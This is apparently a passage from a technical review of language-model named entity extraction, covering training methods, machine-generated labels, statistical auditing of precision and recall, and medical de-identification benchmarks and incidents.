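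The best share probably depends on the system. In *WhisperNER* (2024), which finds names in speech, about 66% worked best, and randomly leaving out types during training also reduced hallucinated tags. Keloth and colleagues kept every sentence without a name of the requested type, 46% of their training set, but did not test training without them.

Newer extractors still over-predict entities. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) reports 11,367 false positives and 1,890 missed names for GLiNER2 on news text from CoNLL2003. An automated system then retrained GLiNER2 on many passages without names and on near misses. The best setup also used a larger model and accepted only predictions scored at 0.99 or above, so the improvement can't be attributed to the negative examples alone.

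The words around a name can also serve as negative examples. In *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write out the whole sentence and tag every word, including those outside any name. This raised F1 on unseen types to 61.8, from 59.0 when training on the names alone. Type errors fell from 16.7% to 14.4%, boundary errors from 3.8% to 3.3%, and missed names from 7.8% to 7.5%. They did not report spurious mentions separately.

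When the model writes out the whole sentence, it sometimes drops, adds or changes a word, and its tags then don't line up with the original words. Ding and colleagues align the two texts by finding their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. If the model leaves out "variant" when it copies the constructed sentence, the other words still line up, and the program can transfer their tags to the original.

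### GLiNER-BioMed

GLiNER reads the requested types and the text together, and turns each type and each span of up to 12 words into a vector. It then scores how well every span matches every type. Yazdani, Stepanov and Teodoro (2026), in *GLiNER-BioMed*, adapted it to medicine with almost no human labelling:

1. They collected about 115,000 passages from medical abstracts, clinical trials, drug labels and patents.
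2. A program marked the noun phrases in 10,000 of them, and OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical language model, gave each phrase a type. Its prompt contained four hand-labelled examples.
3. A smaller model learned from those labels and labelled the other 105,000 passages.
4. GLiNER-BioMed trained on the 105,000 passages, then on 19,000 general texts.

Its F1 was 59.8 under lenient matching on eight biomedical collections it had not trained on. The best general GLiNER scored 53.8, UniversalNER's 7-billion-parameter model 48.6 and OpenBioLLM-70B 36.3.

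The general texts were essential. When the model was trained on the medical passages alone, precision was 70.1% but recall was only 30.1%. Adding the general texts raised recall to 63.2% but lowered precision to 56.7%. Training on the general texts alone gave an F1 of 52.4, so adding the medical passages raised F1 by about 7 points.

The language models in this comparison were weak by current standards. OpenBioLLM-70B ran in compressed form, and the Qwen3 models had their reasoning switched off. On BC5CDR, the two large GLiNER-BioMed designs scored 77 and 82 under lenient matching, while GPT-5 scored 80 under strict matching in the guideline experiments of Kim, Kim and Aizawa. GLiNER-BioMed's advantage over a model like GPT-5 is that it has only about half a billion parameters, so a hospital can run it on its own computers.

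Yazdani and colleagues also tested why OpenBioLLM-70B did so badly. When they gave it the correct spans and asked only for types, F1 rose from 36.3 to 78.6. They conclude that language models are good at choosing types and poor at finding spans. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a model given the correct spans cannot return a spurious mention, and it automatically scored 100 on NCBI Disease, which had only one type in this test. On a collection of patients' posts about medicines, F1 reached only 32.6 even with the correct spans. Most of the errors there were side effects that the model labelled as symptoms, which is true but does not match the annotations.

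### IRRA

IRRA, from Cai and colleagues, tackles missed names and wrong types in separate stages. The first extractor is a Llama 3 8B model trained on many collections. A program then rewrites the training data by replacing or supplementing each type with synonyms and broader terms, so that "university" might become "educational institution". A second extractor learns to correct the mistakes the first one makes on this altered data. It takes the text, the types and the first extractor's draft as input, and returns a fuller list.

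In the next stage, a search program looks up each name in a database of unlabelled text, and an untrained Llama picks the type with the best passage in front of it. The table gives results on CrossNER:

| Extraction | Choice of type | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first extractor | unchanged | 49.1 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| both extractors | unchanged | 69.4 | 49.5 | 57.4 |
| both extractors | with guidelines | 59.0 | 63.8 | 61.2 |
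| both extractors | with retrieved text | 63.4 | 68.5 | 65.7 |
| first extractor | with retrieved text | 53.6 | 72.8 | 61.3 |

The second extractor found many more names, but with somewhat lower precision. Choosing the type then raised precision by 19 points, probably partly by removing duplicates, since the extractors can give one name several types and at most one of them is right. Recall fell by 6 points because the model changed some correct types. Cai and colleagues give the example of "Apple" in a text about fruit, which the model could label as a company if the retrieved passage is about technology.

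The apparent 4.5-point gain from retrieved knowledge in the earlier comparison is therefore its advantage over guidelines. Its gain over no correction is 8.3 points. The database contained text from sources similar to CrossNER's, and a user with private documents may not have text that matches them as closely.

### How many labelled examples are enough

Keloth and colleagues found that training on half of the 22,484 sentences lowered F1 by only 1.1 to 2.7 points compared with training on all of them. Training on a tenth (2,248 sentences containing 2,497 mentions) lowered it by 11.3 to 13.8 points. With a tenth of the sentences, PubMedBERT trailed Llama by 4.3 points on diseases but led by 8.5 on chemicals.

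Labels for other entity types can partly make up for a small collection. Llama reached an F1 of 76.2 on diseases when trained on disease sentences alone, and 87.6 when chemical and gene sentences were added. Precision stayed at 86.9% while recall rose from 67.8% to 88.2%. For genes, which already had 12,500 training sentences, adding the other collections made no difference.

A model that has already learned to extract names needs far fewer examples. One GLiNER-BioMed design went from 54.9 without examples to 70.4 with ten labelled passages per collection, again under lenient matching. Those passages were unusually useful because Yazdani and colleagues chose them to cover every entity type and to contain as many types as possible. They could do this only because the collections were already labelled. Someone starting without labels would have to guess which passages contain the rare types.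 In *GLiNER*, earlier training on ChatGPT's labels added 5.6 points with 100 examples per collection but only 0.8 with up to 10,000.

Labels from one collection may not suit another. The Llama model that scored 88.0 on NCBI Disease scored 66.9 on diseases in BC5CDR, or 81.1 when partial matches were counted. It marked the longest phrase, such as "sustained hypertension", where the correct answer under the BC5CDR guidelines is "hypertension". A hundred documents labelled under the user's own rules may be more useful than a large public collection labelled under different rules.

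Labelled examples can also go in the prompt instead of being used for training. Bai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Better Than You Think*, use statistics from the training labels to choose examples and to recheck words that are often mislabelled. The method still needs labelled data, but on five collections they report results comparable to fine-tuning.

### Letting a large model label the data

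A large model can label thousands of sentences overnight, and a small model can then learn from them. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared this with human labels:

| Collection | Large model, prompted | Small model, machine labels | Small model, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| News | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| WikiGold | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

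The small model scored within about 3 points of the large model and trailed human labels by 9 to 17 points. It costs less to run but learns the large model's mistakes, including its tendency to miss names.

Some small models have beaten the model that labelled their data. *UniversalNER* reports an average F1 of 41.7 for its 7-billion-parameter extractor and 34.9 for ChatGPT, and GLiNER-BioMed beat OpenBioLLM-70B by 23 points. In both cases, the large model's labelling task was easier than its test. When labelling, ChatGPT could choose its own types, and OpenBioLLM-70B received ready-made noun phrases. ChatGPT also did extremely badly on a few collections, such as film queries. On the five CrossNER subjects, the extractor led by only about 1 point (60.0 against 58.9). Someone who asks a large model to find the types the small model will need should expect the pattern in the table.

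Merdjanovska and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of wrong labels during training. Where the small model's prediction disagrees with a token's label, their method can set that token's loss to zero, depending on the model's confidence. One version does this only for words that the large model left unlabelled, to target missed names. Others target spurious mentions or wrong types. The best version for each collection raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points, a small part of the gap to human labels. Applying the method to all errors at once often made results worse, because it discarded too many correct labels.

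Another approach is to correct the labels before training. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* reports that recall dropped noticeably when a model reviewed its own labels with an open-ended instruction. Its method therefore uses separate prompts for spurious mentions, missed mentions and wrong types. The prompt for spurious mentions targets capitalised phrases such as "Table 1" and "Section 3", which the model persistently labelled as entities.

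A user who combines machine labels with a few hand-labelled documents has to decide whether to use the hand-labelled ones for training or for choosing between models. Merdjanovska and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a small clean set helps more as training data. The documents used for the final score still can't be used for either purpose.

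## Auditing the output on one's own documents

Most people who extract names from their own documents have no gold annotation, so they cannot calculate F1. They can still estimate the errors, but the effort depends on the kind of error. A program can search all the output for invented mentions with almost no effort. Wrong types and spurious mentions take more work, because a person has to judge a sample of the predictions. Somebody has to read whole documents to find missed mentions.

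### Sampling the predictions

*Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build large fact databases, recommends judging a few hundred items chosen at random, ideally with several people judging the same ones. Suppose a model has extracted 200,000 names from 10,000 documents. A reviewer picks 400 of them at random, checks each in its sentence against the annotation guidelines, and finds 60 wrong. The estimated precision is 340/400, or 85%, and its 95% interval is

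0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) = 0.85 ± 0.035

So precision is probably between 81.5% and 88.5%. About 30,000 of the 200,000 names are wrong, though the number could plausibly be from 23,000 to 37,000, and the reviewer has found only 60 of them.

The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the collection size, so 400 judgements would work equally well for two million names.

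This formula fails near 0% and 100%. If all 400 names were right, it would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, use for this reason, avoids the problem:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the proportion in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. For 340 correct out of 400, the formula gives 81.2% to 88.2%, almost the same as before. For 400 out of 400, it gives 99.0% to 100%.

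### Clustered errors and rare types

Judging all 20 names in each of 20 documents is faster than opening nearly 400 documents to judge one name in each, but errors tend to cluster within a document. If a report uses "GSS" for the General Social Survey, a model that labels it as a disease will probably do so every time. Twenty judgements from that report then provide much less information than 20 from different documents.

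The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of names judged per document, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document. With 20 names per document and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 400 judgements give about as much information as 138 independent ones. The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect, from 3.5 to 6 points, and the plausible number of wrong names ranges from 18,000 to 42,000.

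Nobody knows ρ in advance, but a program can estimate the margin without it. The program draws 20 of the judged documents at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates precision. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results. With so few documents, the estimate is rough.

Rare entity types need a separate sample. If a type makes up 1% of the predictions, a random sample of 400 will contain about four of them. Even if all four are right, the Wilson interval for that type runs from 51% to 100%. A separate sample of 100 predictions of that type reduces the margin of error to about 7 points. When combining the samples, the reviewer has to weight each type by its share of all the predictions, or the rare type will count for too much.

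### Reading documents to find missed names

Researchers sometimes count a system's output instead of reading the documents to find what it missed. *Sieve-based Coreference Resolution in the Biomedical Domain* (2016) describes a system that extracted events from 1,000 unannotated papers. Raters judged a random sample for precision, and the number of events extracted stood in for recall, although that number also rises when a system returns more false events.

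To estimate recall properly, a reader marks every name in randomly chosen documents without seeing the model's output, then compares the two lists. Documents on which models disagree can also be worth reading to find errors, but including them in the estimate would make recall look worse than it is.

Suppose the reader finds 1,060 names in 50 documents and the model returned 848 of them. Recall is then 80%, with a margin of error of about 4 points if ρ is again 0.1. At 85% precision, 170,000 of the 200,000 extracted names are correct, and these should be 80% of all the names in the collection. The model has therefore missed about 42,500 names, more than the 30,000 it got wrong. The number missed would be about 54,000 at 76% recall and about 32,000 at 84%.

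Exhaustive reading is slow. For *ABCD-LINK* (2025), one researcher took about 11 hours to find 102 links between sentences in peer reviews and the papers under review. Names are much quicker to spot than links, but long documents can still take days.

Human readers miss names too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) is a study of de-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details from medical records so that researchers can use them. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. The models also removed 414 details that the annotators had not marked, many of them local abbreviations such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged all of them to be genuine identifiers.

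The team then added the overlooked terms to the annotation of the ten notes where models and annotators differed most. On those notes, recall with the basic prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, although the output was no worse. The other 90 notes would probably show a smaller drop because models and annotators differed less on them. Still, a reader should recheck the model's extra names before finalizing the list, and should know the institution's own shorthand.

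### Which error costs more

When a hospital removes patients' names from its records, a missed name can expose someone. In a drug database, a missed mention often does little harm because the same drug turns up elsewhere. If misses are independent and recall is 70%, a drug mentioned in four papers has a 99% chance of being found at least once. For a patient whose name appears four times in a record, even 95% recall gives only an 81% chance of removing every occurrence. False drug names, by contrast, accumulate in the database as papers are added, and a reader may take them for real findings.

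F1 treats the two errors alike. Palacios and colleagues also report F2, which counts recall more heavily:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

A system with 95% precision and 80% recall has the same F1 as one with 80% precision and 95% recall, about 0.87. Their F2 scores are 0.83 and 0.92.

Comparing the errors directly is often more informative. On the Houston notes with the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about 211 identifiers and made 679 redactions that the annotators had not. DeepSeek V3.2 missed about 90 but made 2,264 such redactions. Choosing DeepSeek therefore means accepting about 13 extra redactions for each additional identifier it catches.

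Those extra redactions can remove medical facts. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025), a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 wrong redactions by each of several systems. Llama 3.3's wrong redactions changed clinically relevant information 18% of the time in referral letters and 50% of the time in hospital discharge summaries. Physicians rated about three-quarters of these changes as high-impact. If the same proportions applied to DeepSeek's 13 extra redactions, roughly two to five would remove important medical information. The real figure may be lower, since some of the 13 are probably identifiers that the annotators overlooked.

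Priorities for the same task can also differ by setting. *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent, 2026) reports a fear that AI will withhold too much when agencies answer public records requests.

### Two tests of de-identification

Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested five general-purpose models and four purpose-built tools on 3,650 records from hospitals in Oxford. Two clinicians annotated every record. Microsoft's de-identification service did best, with 95.0% recall and 92.8% precision. GPT-4, with ten examples in the prompt, reached 92.4% recall and 87.4% precision. The records contain about five identifying words each, so if misses were independent, Microsoft's service would miss at least one identifying word in roughly 22% of records, and GPT-4 would do so in roughly 32%.

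The models had to return the whole record with the identifiers replaced, and Kuo and colleagues counted any added text as hallucination. They found none from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 but some from three small open models. Gemma 7B always added text, including a made-up injury and treatment advice. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini added explanations or strings of punctuation, but not when the prompt contained ten examples.

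The reviewers examined 50 outputs for each model and prompt. By the Wilson formula, 50 outputs with no hallucinations are compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. The same limitation applies to a user who reads a few dozen outputs and sees nothing wrong. Bringing the upper limit below 1% takes about 380 outputs with no hallucinations.

The study also doesn't show how well the tools remove the names of patients and their relatives, which is what matters most to patients. Only 31 of the 6,901 names in the records were theirs, and the rest belonged to staff. Kuo and colleagues considered 31 too few to score. Even if a tool had removed all 31, its true recall on such names could have been as low as 89%.

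GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 on general tissue reports but 0.672 on X-ray reports about bones and joints. An average over a hospital's records could hide a difference that large, so each kind of document needs its own check. *Morpheus* (2026), a test of de-identification on Greek clinical text, reports results separately for each kind of information, with intervals. Its system removed 2,781 of 2,977 indirect identifiers (93.4%, interval 92.5% to 94.3%) and preserved 546 of 554 clinical abbreviations.

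RedactionBench covers more than medicine. It consists of 200 documents, from bank statements and court forms to computer logs. Brynjólfsson and colleagues divide the sensitive details into mandatory ones, which nobody should share in any setting, and contextual ones, which are sensitive only in some circumstances. The R-Score measures how well a system redacts them:

R-Score = mandatory details covered / (all mandatory details + contextual penalties + false-positive penalties)

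A system can leave a contextual detail uncovered without penalty, but it loses points for covering only part of one. Suppose a document has ten mandatory details, and a system covers eight fully, covers half of the ninth and misses the tenth. It also covers half of a contextual detail and redacts part of one harmless phrase. Its score is 8.5 / (10 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.74.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score of the 35 models, 0.71. Its median score was 0.78, but it scored 0.45 or less on a fifth of the documents. It averaged 0.90 on everyday business documents such as pay slips, and 0.44 on logs. On a subset of 48 documents, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and the majority decisions of human participants scored 0.77.

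The R-Score is a poor guide for someone removing patients' names, because it penalises a leak and a needless redaction almost equally. In a document with ten mandatory details, one complete miss gives a score of 0.90 and one small false redaction gives 0.91.

The 85 human participants redacted 89.4% of mandatory details and left 94.1% of harmless text alone, but they redacted only 47.7% of contextual details. Some people redacted nearly all of these and others hardly any. Unless an audit starts with written rules for contextual details, its result will depend on who judges them.

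### Evidence of harm

No published case seems to trace harm to a name that a general-purpose model invented, mislabelled or missed. The nearest case involves amounts of money. In 2025, an engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency used older OpenAI models to review Department of Veterans Affairs contracts. ProPublica found that the models valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

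The program passed only the first 10,000 characters of each contract to the models. ProPublica notes that the correct values were available in public databases. Some of the wrong values were real numbers from elsewhere on the page, so a string search would not have flagged them. The department later cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the engineer's list, but nobody has shown that a wrong value led to any of those decisions. The engineer said staff corrected the errors.

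The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* describes a résumé-scanning tool at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement that classed people with no police background as former officers, so some went to field offices without full training. According to Futurism, the tool accepted any résumé containing the word "officer", including "mall security officer". If so, it may not have been a language model.

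The harm from missed names is well documented, but it has not been shown to result from a model's error. PBS (2026) reports that the US Justice Department withdrew several thousand documents about the financier Jeffrey Epstein after lawyers said that poor redaction had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. The department blamed "technical or human error". Phang (2026), a plaintiff in a lawsuit over the files, wrote that the department had admitted using AI software to redact them. There is no evidence that the software caused the missed names.

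Before the Justice Department released the Epstein files, the victims' lawyers gave it a list of 350 names. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, they said that the department had not run even a basic search for those names afterwards. A hospital can easily run such a search by checking its de-identified notes for every name in its patient register. The search will miss some identifiers, such as the nicknames and family names that Michigan Public (2026) reports victims and their lawyers kept finding in the Epstein files.

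### A decision procedure

1. Before running the model, write down the lowest acceptable precision and recall for each entity type that matters.
2. Search the text for every returned name, and remove or repair those without support.
3. Judge 400 random predictions, plus 100 of each important rare type. Read at least 50 random documents in full, and more if the use can tolerate very few misses.
4. Compare the lower end of each interval with the limits from step 1. If a limit falls inside the interval, enlarge the sample before deciding.

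| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| precision and recall both meet their limits | use the output as is, and repeat the audit when the model, prompt or kind of document changes |
| recall is high enough, but precision is not | use it with review, and have a person check every returned name |
| recall is too low | add the missing rules to the prompt, then train on labelled documents if that is not enough |
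| recall is still too low after training | do not use it, unless people will also read every document |

Reviewing every name in a set of 200,000 would take about 556 hours at ten seconds each, so it may be more practical to review only the entity types with low precision.

On the Houston notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 61 local identifiers with the basic prompt and 13 with added rules that named four categories of them. However, Palacios and colleagues had found those categories by studying errors on the same notes. A user who changes the prompt or trains a model on the audited documents needs a fresh random sample for the next audit.
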